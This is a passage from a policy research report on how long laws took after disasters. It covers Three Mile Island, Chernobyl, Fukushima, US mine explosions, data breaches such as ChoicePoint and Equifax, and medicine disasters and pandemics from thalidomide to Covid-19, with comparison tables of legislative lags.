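The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania began on March 28, 1979, and around 140,000 people left the area. Congress responded through the annual bill that authorized the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. The bill required the commission to license new plants only where an adequate emergency plan existed, and it raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000. President Carter signed it on June 30, 1980, 15.1 months after the accident and nine months into the budget year it covered.

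The law passed after Three Mile Island took about as long as the one after the *Exxon Valdez*, but it was much smaller. Birkland judged that the accident had less concrete results than the Alaska spill because its effects were hard to see and nuclear politics was already polarized. Much of the change came from the industry and its regulator instead. In December 1979 the industry set up an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance, and in August 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended emergency planning to existing plants by its own rule.

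Chernobyl produced the fastest international response. Reactor 4 exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation on April 28. Five months later, on September 26, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a country to warn others quickly of an accident whose radiation could cross borders, and the other sets up a way to request and give help.

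The Option Space, a blog on AI governance, attributes the speed mainly to the agency, which had technical experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as an existing member. It argues that without the agency, governments would probably have needed years to create a forum. They also had a text to start from, because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on sharing information about accidents in the two years before Chernobyl. Governments had not rejected any part of these guidelines as unworkable.

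The conventions were also easy to accept because they required countries to report accidents but did not regulate how reactors were run. Countries did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until June 1994, more than eight years after the accident. Chernobyl is among either the fastest or the slowest cases here, depending on which treaty counts as the response.

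The Fukushima accident, which began on March 11, 2011, had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Internationally it led only to a non-binding action plan, which IAEA members endorsed that September. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-lasting contamination. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in February 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

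National governments did more. A law dated June 27, 2012, 15.6 months after the accident, replaced Japan's nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and gave the new regulator authority to apply updated standards to old reactors. Within five months of the accident, Germany had a law in force to close all its reactors by the end of 2022, although the radiation had done no measurable harm there. The German law largely restored a phase-out that an earlier government had enacted in 2002 and that Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition had loosened only months before the accident.

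### Mine disasters

On November 20, 1968, an explosion at a coal mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. President Johnson had sent Congress a mine safety bill that September, but it had not passed. In the months after the explosion, miners organized around black lung, the disease caused by breathing coal dust, and tens of thousands went on strike in West Virginia in early 1969. The federal law that followed limited dust, required four inspections a year of every underground mine, and paid benefits to disabled miners. President Nixon objected to the cost of the benefits but signed it on December 30, 1969, 13.3 months after the explosion. The strikes make it hard to attribute the whole law to the explosion.

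The Sago mine explosion, also in West Virginia, trapped 13 miners on January 2, 2006. Only one survived, and most of the others died of carbon monoxide poisoning while waiting for rescue. West Virginia passed a law within the month. Two more fatal accidents, a fire in January and an explosion in Kentucky in May, kept the subject in the news. The Senate passed the MINER Act unanimously, only 37 House members opposed it, and President George W. Bush signed it on June 15. The lag was 5.4 months, the shortest for any U.S. federal law here.

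Lawmakers had no finished bill ready, but the law they passed was narrow. It dealt mostly with what had gone wrong after the explosion at Sago, so it required mines to store more breathable air, install better communication and tracking equipment, and report accidents within 15 minutes. It also raised fines. The mining industry and the miners' union could both accept most of these changes.

The explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine on April 5, 2010, was the deadliest American coal mine accident in forty years. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, had a long record of safety violations, so a House bill proposed tougher enforcement. It would have given inspectors subpoena power, made it easier to shut dangerous mines, and increased criminal penalties. Industry groups and most Republicans opposed it, arguing that the investigation was not finished.

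House leaders brought the bill to a vote on December 8, a month after Democrats had lost their majority, under a procedure that limits debate but requires two thirds of those voting. The bill got 214 votes to 193, 58 short of two thirds. Sponsors introduced it again in later Congresses without success. One small provision had already become law in the Dodd-Frank financial reform, which Obama signed in July 2010. It requires mining companies listed on the stock market to disclose serious safety violations to investors. That changes what a company must report but not how it runs a mine, and counting it would show a law passing within 3.5 months even though the main bill failed.

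### The cases side by side

In the table, a ready bill is a proposal drafted and debated before the event. Where no binding law followed, the number in brackets is the time to the last action shown. Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* are also the five disasters in the economist Matthew Kahn's study of votes in Congress.

| Event | Date known | Responding law or last action | Lag in months | Ready bill? |
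|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmington | Nov. 20, 1968 | Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, Dec. 30, 1969 | 13.3 | Yes |
| Seveso | July 10, 1976 | European directive, June 24, 1982 | 71.5 | No |
| *Argo Merchant* | Dec. 15, 1976 | Bills died, Oct. 15, 1978 | None (22.0) | Yes |
| Love Canal | Aug. 2, 1978 | Superfund, Dec. 11, 1980 | 28.3 | Partly: for spills, not old dumps |
| Three Mile Island | March 28, 1979 | Emergency planning provision, June 30, 1980 | 15.1 | Only the yearly bill that carried it |
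| Bhopal (US response) | Dec. 3, 1984 | Right-to-know law, Oct. 17, 1986 | 22.4 | Only the Superfund renewal that carried it |
| Chernobyl | April 28, 1986 | Two conventions adopted, Sept. 26, 1986 | 5.0 | Partly: voluntary guidelines |
| *Exxon Valdez* | March 24, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, Aug. 18, 1990 | 16.8 | Yes |
| Sago | Jan. 2, 2006 | MINER Act, June 15, 2006 | 5.4 | No |
| Upper Big Branch | April 5, 2010 | Bill defeated in the House, Dec. 8, 2010 | None (8.1) | No |
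| Deepwater Horizon | April 20, 2010 | CLEAR Act died, Dec. 22, 2010 | None (8.1) | Partly: leasing reform, not spill rules |
| Fukushima (international) | March 11, 2011 | Non-binding action plan, Sept. 22, 2011 | None (6.4) | No |
| Fukushima (Japan) | March 11, 2011 | New regulator and standards, June 27, 2012 | 15.6 | No |

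## How long did laws take after data breaches and cyberattacks?

Laws after the best-known data breaches usually came within eleven months, while most laws after industrial accidents took more than a year. But the quick laws were narrow or came from state legislatures. No breach has led the US Congress to pass a general law on how companies must protect personal data or what they must tell people after losing it. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) gives four examples of very large breaches: Adobe in 2013, Adult Friend Finder in 2016, Equifax in 2017 and Facebook in 2021. Each exposed more than 140 million records or accounts, but only the Equifax breach led to a federal law.

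### From one state to fifty

In April 2002, hackers broke into a California data center that held payroll records for about 265,000 state workers, including legislators. The workers learned of it in late May. On September 25, about four months later, the governor signed the country's first breach-notification law, which requires businesses and state agencies to tell Californians when an intruder has obtained their unencrypted personal data.

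No other state passed a similar law in 2003 or 2004. In February 2005, the public learned that ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold files on people to employers and insurers, had sold some to criminals posing as small businesses. ChoicePoint at first notified about 35,000 people, all in California, the only state that required it to. Officials in other states protested, and the company notified about 110,000 more. Even the combined total left out people affected before California's law took effect in July 2003.

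Arkansas passed a similar law on March 31, 2005, six weeks after news of the ChoicePoint breach broke. More than half the states passed laws after the breach, mostly on California's model, according to *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (Bingisser, 2008). These states could copy a statute that was already working, which was better than having a bill ready.

The table counts states by the year they passed their first law. It uses the statutes listed in Hamilton (2025), a law journal article, but dates Colorado, Florida and New Jersey by their original laws. The last column is a survival curve for the 49 states that had no law when the ChoicePoint breach became public.

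| Year | New laws | Total states | Share of the 49 still without a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2003–2004 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 2005 | 21 | 22 | 57% |
| 2006 | 11 | 33 | 35% |
| 2007 | 5 | 38 | 24% |
| 2008 | 6 | 44 | 12% |
| 2009 | 1 | 45 | 10% |
| 2010 | 1 | 46 | 8% |
| 2014 | 1 | 47 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1 | 48 | 4% |
| 2018 | 2 | 50 | 0% |

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, also counts 45 states at the end of 2009. Hamilton's own total for 2008 is 43, one fewer than the total here.

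The jump from no new laws in two years to 21 in one is strong evidence that the ChoicePoint breach mattered. The window seems to have stayed open for more than a year or two. From 2005 to 2008, a state without a law had about a 41 percent chance of passing one in a given year, and the rate was as high in 2008 as in 2005. From 2009 to 2018, the chance was about 16 percent.

The rate stayed high partly because there were more breaches. Thieves took a laptop holding data on 26.5 million veterans in 2006, and in 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed the theft of tens of millions of card numbers. States could also copy each other's laws, and legislative calendars spread out the dates when they passed them. The legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota normally meet only in odd-numbered years. All four acted in 2005, and if they hadn't, they would have had to wait until 2007.

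California's law, the first, also helped bring about the event that led to the others, because without it ChoicePoint might never have told the public about its breach. Romanosky and colleagues note that reported breaches rise after a state passes a notification law, because companies must now disclose them. Breaches that would have stayed secret can then become focusing events.

The last two states to pass breach notification laws, South Dakota and Alabama, did so in March 2018, thirteen years after the ChoicePoint story and within seven months of the Equifax announcement. Alabama's governor signed its law on March 28, according to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Law Chart* (2023). The Equifax breach may have persuaded them, though both states had gone without a law through many earlier breaches.

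Notification laws are relatively easy to pass because they cost the state almost nothing and let companies choose their own security. Studies disagree on whether they work. Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by 5.7 percent on average between 2002 and 2009. Vaaler and Greenwood, using data up to 2019, found no lasting reduction in breaches or identity theft.

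### Why Congress has passed no general law

Congress also had a bill ready. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a national breach notification law in 2003, and committees held at least four hearings on the subject in 2005. The House passed a bill in December 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

Consumer groups and businesses have both asked for a single national standard, but they disagree about whether it should replace state laws, the same issue that held up the oil spill bill for fourteen years. Delay has probably made agreement harder, because each new state law gives more officials and residents something to lose.

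The dispute now extends beyond notification to how companies may collect and use personal data. A House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 to 2 in July 2022, but it never reached the floor, partly because Californians objected to its effect on their state's law. A similar bill failed in 2024. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican committee chair, introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. At a hearing in June, Republicans argued for one national standard and Democrats defended stronger state protections, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026).

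The United States therefore still had no general federal privacy law in late September 2026. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, of the privacy organization IAPP, told Quinlan that the chance of one passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small." Any bill this Congress has not passed will expire when it ends in January 2027. Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have recently enacted broad privacy laws that take effect in 2027.

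### Five breaches and the laws that followed

The public learned of the breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) on June 4, 2015. President Obama signed the Cybersecurity Act 6.5 months later, on December 18, as part of a large spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. The act's best-known part lets companies share technical signs of an attack with the government and each other, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. The House had passed earlier versions in 2012 and 2013.

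The information-sharing part had little to do with the breach, in which the attackers logged in with a contractor's credentials. Another part, which senators drafted after the breach, was more relevant because it requires federal agencies to encrypt sensitive data and strengthen their logins. The information-sharing part had a ten-year limit. In November 2026, infrastructure companies' associations asked Congress to renew it for another ten years, citing threats from AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

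Equifax, which keeps credit records on most American adults, announced on September 7, 2017, that hackers had reached the data of about 143 million people, later revised to 147 million. Members of Congress proposed stricter security rules and larger penalties. Congress instead gave people the right to freeze their credit files for free, which stops most lenders from opening new accounts in their names. Credit agencies had been able to charge for this in many states. President Trump signed the change on May 24, 2018, 8.5 months after the announcement, as part of a law that loosened rules for smaller banks. The freeze provision does not require Equifax to guard its data better.

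California passed its privacy act only 3.4 months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, but the push for a privacy law had begun earlier. On March 17, 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was already collecting signatures to put a privacy measure on California's November ballot. Technology companies feared the measure, partly because it would have been hard for legislators to amend. Mactaggart offered to withdraw it if legislators passed a privacy law by June 28, the last day for withdrawals.

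Legislators rewrote an existing bill in about a week and passed it without a dissenting vote, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on June 28. The act's findings mention Cambridge Analytica, so it counts as a response to that scandal. But Mactaggart's deadline determined when it passed, much as the expiry of aviation taxes determined the timing of the law after the Buffalo crash.

On May 7, 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast, and drivers emptied gas stations across the Southeast. The attack renewed interest in a national law on reporting cyberattacks, which a federal commission had recommended in March 2020. Negotiators left it out of the annual defense bill in December 2021. The Senate unanimously passed a version on March 1, 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Biden signed it into law as part of a spending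 bill on March 15, about ten months after the attack.

The law came 10.3 months after the pipeline attack. However, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also links the law to the SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which hackers reached federal agencies through a routine software update. The lag would be 15 months if counted from December 2020, when the public learned of that campaign. The invasion probably also explains part of the timing.

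Australia moved fastest. The phone company Optus announced on September 22, 2022, that an attacker had taken data on up to 9.8 million customers. The government introduced a bill on October 26, after the health insurer Medibank had also disclosed an attack. The bill became law on December 12, a lag of 2.7 months, half that of the MINER Act. It raised the maximum fine for serious or repeated privacy breaches from A$2.2 million to at least A$50 million and gave the privacy regulator more powers. A previous government had published a draft that would have raised fines in 2021. Wider changes, including a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, became law only in December 2024, 26.6 months after the Optus announcement.

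### Why the start date is hard to fix

A data breach is harder to notice than an oil spill because the thief copies the data and leaves the original in place. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes how criminals collected 56 million card numbers from Home Depot's store registers over several months in 2014. The company apparently did not know until Brian Krebs, an independent journalist, reported it on September 2. A breached organization may also wait before telling anyone, sometimes because police ask it to. This table shows how much the lag before a law, in months, depends on the starting day.

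| Event | From the theft or break-in | From the day the organization learned of it | From the day the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | 12.1 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Equifax | 12.4 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Cambridge Analytica | About 48 | 30.6 | 3.4 |
| Colonial Pipeline | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

The dates for Colonial Pipeline are close together because ransomware attackers have to announce themselves to get paid. Even the date an event became public can be uncertain. *The Guardian* reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data in a presidential campaign, but the story drew far less attention than the one in 2018. Counting from the 2015 article gives a lag of 30.6 months instead of 3.4. The 2018 date is better here because a focusing event has to be widely noticed.

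Official notices do not always make clear when a breach happened. In *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Bisogni studied 445 notices from 2014 and concluded that companies should state both when a breach happened and when they detected it.

### From statute to working rule

The incident-reporting law will require companies in critical sectors such as energy to report a serious cyberattack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24, but these requirements have not yet taken effect. Congress left the details, including which companies and incidents the law covers, to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, so most companies would have waited about three and a half years even if CISA had met every deadline.

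CISA published its proposal in April 2024. Many companies replied that the rule would cover too many firms and overlap with other reporting rules. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline. A lapse in its funding then forced it to postpone public meetings planned for the spring of 2026. In July 2026 it was aiming to finish the rule by September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

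CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. According to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), it was still pending on November 10. That was almost 56 months after Biden signed the law, and writing the rule has already taken more than five times as long as passing the statute. The rule's text is not public. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the White House has cleared many final rules within weeks.

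An agency that already has the power it needs can move much faster. Twenty days after the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security as well as airports, ordered major pipeline operators to report cyberattacks within 12 hours. This second lag also depends on how much a statute leaves regulators to decide. Free credit freezes began four months after Trump signed the law, because Congress had specified what credit agencies had to do. California's privacy act took effect after 18 months, and the state attorney general's detailed rules followed in August 2020, more than two years after the signing.

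### The cases side by side

Congress had still not passed a general law in response to the ChoicePoint breach by late September 2026, so the case is censored and the number in brackets is the time to that date.

| Event | Date known | Responding law or last action | Lag in months | Ready bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California payroll hack | Late May 2002 | State notification law, Sept. 25, 2002 | About 4 | Partly: a bill from that February |
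| ChoicePoint (first state to respond) | Feb. 14, 2005 | Arkansas notification law, March 31, 2005 | 1.5 | Yes: California's statute |
| ChoicePoint (federal) | Feb. 14, 2005 | No general law by Sept. 25, 2026 | None (259.4) | Yes: a 2003 Senate bill |
| OPM | June 4, 2015 | Cybersecurity Act, Dec. 18, 2015 | 6.5 | Partly: for information sharing |
| Equifax | Sept. 7, 2017 | Free credit freezes, May 24, 2018 | 8.5 | No |
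| Cambridge Analytica | March 17, 2018 | California privacy act, June 28, 2018 | 3.4 | Yes: a ballot measure |
| Colonial Pipeline | May 7, 2021 | Incident-reporting law, March 15, 2022 | 10.3 | Partly: a commission's proposal |
| Optus | Sept. 22, 2022 | Higher privacy penalties, Dec. 12, 2022 | 2.7 | Partly: a 2021 draft |

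## How long did laws take after pandemics and medicine disasters?

After each of three medicine disasters, the US Congress passed a law within fourteen months. After SARS and Covid-19, lasting rules took between two and more than five years. But the speed of legislation does not depend only on the kind of disaster. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Congress took less than three months from the day most Americans heard about it to pass a law, while the British Parliament took almost seven years.

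### Poisonings with a bill already waiting

In 1937, American drug law, which dated from 1906, did not require companies to test a medicine before selling it. That September the S.E. Massengill Company shipped a raspberry-flavored liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had safely prescribed as a tablet for streptococcal infections. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison. The American Medical Association received reports of deaths on October 11 and soon issued warnings through newspapers and radio. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

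Selling an untested poison was legal. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution," the FDA would have had no legal authority to recover it. Inspectors retrieved all but about six of the 240 gallons.

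According to *Part II* of the FDA's official history, a bill to replace the 1906 law had been in Congress for five years and had stalled, although legislators had settled most of their disagreements by then. President Roosevelt signed it on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the warnings. Its best-known provision, which required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, was added late because of the elixir.

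The harm from thalidomide emerged much more slowly. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a study of the 1938 law, lists it among the "slowly materializing epidemics" that scholars credit with producing regulation, in contrast to instantaneous disasters such as Bhopal. A West German company began selling the drug in the late 1950s, and doctors in many countries recommended it for morning sickness. On November 20, 1961, the pediatrician Widukind Lenz told a medical meeting that he suspected it of causing birth defects. More than 10,000 babies were affected worldwide.

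The United States had not approved thalidomide, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence that it was safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a drug bill after a long investigation of the industry. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Kefauver alerted the press to the drug's effects in July 1962 to revive the bill, which he later said had been losing momentum. On July 15 the *Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page. Americans then learned that the company had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets, which about 20,000 patients took in a loosely run trial. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant.

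President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on October 10, 1962. That was 2.8 months after the *Post* story and 10.7 months after Lenz's announcement. The July story is the better starting point for the United States because few Americans had noticed the earlier reports, and 2018 is the better starting point for Cambridge Analytica for the same reason. But the short lag is weak evidence of how fast Congress can work, because Kefauver helped choose when the event became news and already had a bill by then.

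The amendments also went well beyond the problems that thalidomide had exposed. They gave the FDA control over trials in patients, which the disaster had shown to be necessary, but they also required companies to prove that a drug works, although thalidomide's effectiveness as a sedative was not in doubt. Opponents argued that this would slow research and raise prices. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it, though this comparison alone cannot establish how much of the fall the law caused.

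### Britain's slower response to thalidomide

The British distributor withdrew thalidomide in December 1961, after hundreds of affected babies had been born in Britain. The Spectator's *Living with Drugs*, published in 1966, recalled an outcry for legislation "which could not be ignored." Ministers responded with a voluntary scheme rather than a law. A committee under Lord Cohen had recommended the scheme, according to Hansard's *Medicines Bill*, the record of a later parliamentary debate. From 1963 a panel of doctors, the Committee on Safety of Drugs, reviewed companies' evidence before new drugs went on sale.

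A Labour government took office in October 1964 and set up a wider inquiry into the drug industry the following May. The inquiry published its recommendations in September 1967, according to the British campaign group Social Audit, and ministers then prepared a bill. The Medicines Act became law on October 25, 1968, about 83 months after the withdrawal. It replaced the voluntary scheme with compulsory licenses, but it did not take effect until 1971, and even then it covered only new drugs. Thousands of older drugs stayed on sale, and officials did not finish reviewing them until 1990, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, a history of a hormone pregnancy test.

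The voluntary scheme probably made a law seem less urgent, as the Interior Department's new rules did after Deepwater Horizon. It also gave the government several years' experience of reviewing drugs, which may have made the eventual act easier to write. Public alarm from 1961 is very unlikely to have lasted until 1968, so the act looks more like ordinary government business than a result of a legislative window.

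Thalidomide harmed far fewer families in the United States than in Britain, yet Congress acted much sooner than Parliament. A bill already in Congress seems to explain this better than the scale of the harm does, although the two countries' governments differ in many other ways.

### The 2012 meningitis outbreak

In autumn 2012, patients who had received steroid injections for back pain began developing fungal meningitis. The injections came from the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy, and contained mold. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) eventually counted 753 infections and 64 deaths in 20 states.

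Compounding means mixing a medicine to suit a particular patient, and states traditionally supervise the pharmacies that do it. This pharmacy was instead shipping large batches across the country. The FDA's power over it was unclear because the Supreme Court had struck down part of a 1997 law on compounding, and lower courts disagreed about whether the rest still applied. In 2007, three senators had drafted a bill to settle the question, but pharmacists lobbied against it and the senators never introduced it.

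Federal health officials warned the public about mold-contaminated steroids on October 4, 2012. Both chambers of Congress passed the Drug Quality and Security Act by voice vote, and President Obama signed it on November 27, 2013, 13.8 months after the warning. The act restored the rest of the 1997 law and created a voluntary category for large compounding businesses, which must follow stricter manufacturing standards and accept FDA inspections if they register. The other half of the act set up a system for tracing prescription drugs from factory to pharmacy. That system was unrelated to the contamination, and Congress had considered and dropped it earlier in 2012.

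### SARS and the health regulations

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) infected more than 8,000 people and killed more than 770 after it emerged in China in November 2002. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert on March 12, 2003. The International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks, at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to report SARS.

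WHO's members had asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995, but work had moved slowly. They adopted the new regulations on May 23, 2005, 26.4 months after the SARS alert. By then SARS had been over for almost two years, although a dangerous bird flu in Southeast Asia had given negotiators another reason to finish. The new regulations required countries to report any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the disease. They took effect in June 2007, which was quick for an international agreement, because they bind every member that does not opt out by a deadline and no legislature has to ratify them.

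Mike Ryan, the former head of WHO's emergencies program, said that global health systems have often changed only after crises, citing SARS, Ebola and Covid-19, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). The legal response to Ebola was much weaker, however. After the 2014 epidemic in West Africa, WHO's members set up the emergencies program in 2016 but added no new binding duties to the regulations.

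### Relief and preparedness after Covid-19

Health officials in Wuhan publicly reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019. The first American spending law came 2.2 months later, but a law that only provides relief money does not count as a responding law. President Biden signed the first federal law meant to prepare for the next pandemic, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, on December 29, 2022. That was 35.9 months after the Wuhan report.

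Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, wrote the act together, and their committee approved it 20 to 2 in March 2022. It passed nine months later, as part of the year-end spending bill that Congress had to pass. By then Burr was about to retire, and that Congress was about to end. The act requires the Senate to confirm the director of the CDC and creates a White House office for pandemic preparedness. Congressional leaders left out an independent inquiry into the pandemic that the committee had supported.

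International rules took longer. WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations on June 1, 2024, which was 53 months after the Wuhan notice. The amendments added a higher level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency," and took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected them.

A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, took longer still, at 64.7 months. Governments created a negotiating body in December 2021, almost two years into the pandemic, and it produced a text after 13 formal rounds of talks, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the treaty on May 20, 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the Assembly in a video that "we're not going to participate in that," according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge* (2025).

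No country can sign the treaty yet, because negotiators postponed the hardest subject, which was how countries should share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and what they should get in return. The Assembly has to adopt an annex on this before the agreement opens for signature, and 60 countries must then ratify it. Members missed their first deadline in May 2026. Writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHA79*) mainly blame rich countries' reluctance to require a binding contract whenever a company obtains a pathogen. African governments have proposed that countries keep control of the samples and data, and that manufacturers have to sign such contracts to use them.

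The ninth meeting of the negotiating group opened on November 2, 2026, and also ended without a finished annex. The new target is the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who co-chaired the talks on the main treaty, warned in September that a long negotiation loses the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start. By November she was returning to help lead the annex talks, Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

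Having an existing international agency was not enough to produce a pandemic treaty quickly, although The Option Space credits one for the speed of the Chernobyl conventions. WHO had expert staff, nearly universal membership and experience drafting agreements. But the Chernobyl conventions dealt with warnings and emergency help, while the pandemic treaty's annex would determine who gets vaccines first and what drug companies owe for the data they use.

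### Does a pandemic count as a focusing event?

DeLeo and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first checked Covid-19 against Birkland's definition, of which it clearly met only the harm criterion. They then compared the attention it drew with that drawn by earlier outbreaks. For each quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, they counted how often the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* mentioned Covid-19, SARS, bird flu, swine flu or Ebola. They used a regression to estimate how those counts rose with the number of human cases worldwide.

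Covid-19 was far ahead of the others. An increase of one standard deviation in its cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Congressional Record* and over 300 percent more *Times* stories. These figures treat the coefficients of a logarithmic model as percentages, which understates large effects. The estimates also use data from only nine months of the pandemic.

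For bird flu, an increase of about eight human cases went with 32 percent more entries in the *Congressional Record*. So few cases cause little harm overall, so members of Congress were presumably reacting to what the virus might do. Congress also reconsidered how emergency health programs were organized and how vaccine liability worked, although the feared pandemic never came. DeLeo and colleagues think a slow threat can leave time for such preparation. By contrast, most of what Congress enacted during the 2009 swine flu pandemic paid for vaccines.

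They concluded that Covid-19 had still taken over the agenda much as a focusing event would, and they proposed sorting events by how fast the harm builds up and how long it lasts. The proposal seems sensible, but the study measures attention, and its data stop more than two years before the PREVENT Pandemics Act. They predicted that Congress would probably reform public health once the pandemic receded, perhaps on the scale of the changes after September 11, but the reform Congress passed was much smaller.

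### What a window means when the event lasts for years

After an oil spill, alarm peaks early, and legislators can start work on a remedy as it fades. A pandemic keeps causing alarm, but it also keeps legislators busy. From March to June 2020, members of Congress mostly worked from home, and the House and Senate held three sets of votes, all on Covid-19, and postponed everything else. A relief law was therefore very likely to pass in those months, but a preparedness law probably had little chance.

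DeLeo and colleagues suggest that a long crisis opens several windows, and that milestones such as the first 100,000 deaths may draw more attention than the daily count. If so, a single lag counted from the first day combines several windows. The useful window may instead open only as the emergency winds down. The table shows how many months the choice of start date adds to or removes from the lag. WHO first called Covid-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020, and ended its global emergency on May 5, 2023.

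| Response | From the Wuhan notice | From "pandemic" | From the end of the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US relief law | 2.2 | 0.2 before | 38.0 before |
| PREVENT Pandemics Act | 35.9 | 33.6 | 4.2 before |
| Amended health regulations | 53.0 | 50.7 | 12.9 |
| Pandemic Agreement adopted | 64.7 | 62.3 | 24.5 |

Counting from the end of the emergency makes the international responses look about as quick as the laws after many industrial accidents, but it gives the American act a negative lag because the act passed before the emergency ended. The end date is also partly political, since governments choose when to declare an emergency over. The first public warning is a better starting point, though the time from warning to law doesn't measure how long legislators worked on the problem.

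A long crisis also gives people more time to divide over it. In the master's thesis *Congress in Crisis*, Froseth (2021) found that Congress passed bills related to September 11 at about four times the rate of other bills, but passed Covid-19 bills at about 75 percent of the rate for all bills. Froseth attributes the difference to public opinion, which was united after the attacks and split over the pandemic. The passage rate also depends on how many bills members introduce, so it can be low even when Congress passes a lot of pandemic legislation.

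### The cases side by side

Doctors could link each medicine to the harm it did, but the origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute, and a pandemic someone caused with the help of AI might be just as hard to trace. As before, where no binding law followed, the number in brackets is the time to the last action.

| Event | Date known | Responding law or last action | Lag in months | Ready bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
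| Sulfanilamide elixir | Mid-October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 25, 1938 | About 8 | Yes, except for the new-drug section |
| Thalidomide (Britain) | December 1961 | Medicines Act, Oct. 25, 1968 | About 83 | No |
| Thalidomide (US) | July 15, 1962 | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, Oct. 10, 1962 | 2.8 | Yes |
| SARS | March 12, 2003 | Revised health regulations, May 23, 2005 | 26.4 | Partly: a revision begun in 1995 |
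| Meningitis outbreak | Oct. 4, 2012 | Drug Quality and Security Act, Nov. 27, 2013 | 13.8 | Partly: a 2007 draft |
| Ebola (international) | Aug. 8, 2014 | WHO emergencies program, May 2016 | None (about 22) | No |
| Covid-19 (US) | Dec. 31, 2019 | PREVENT Pandemics Act, Dec. 29, 2022 | 35.9 | No |
| Covid-19 (health regulations) | Dec. 31, 2019 | Amendments adopted, June 1, 2024 | 53.0 | No |
| Covid-19 (new treaty) | Dec. 31, 2019 | Pandemic Agreement adopted, May 20, 2025; not yet open for signature | 64.7 | No |

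## How long did laws take after crashes, financial collapses and armed attacks?

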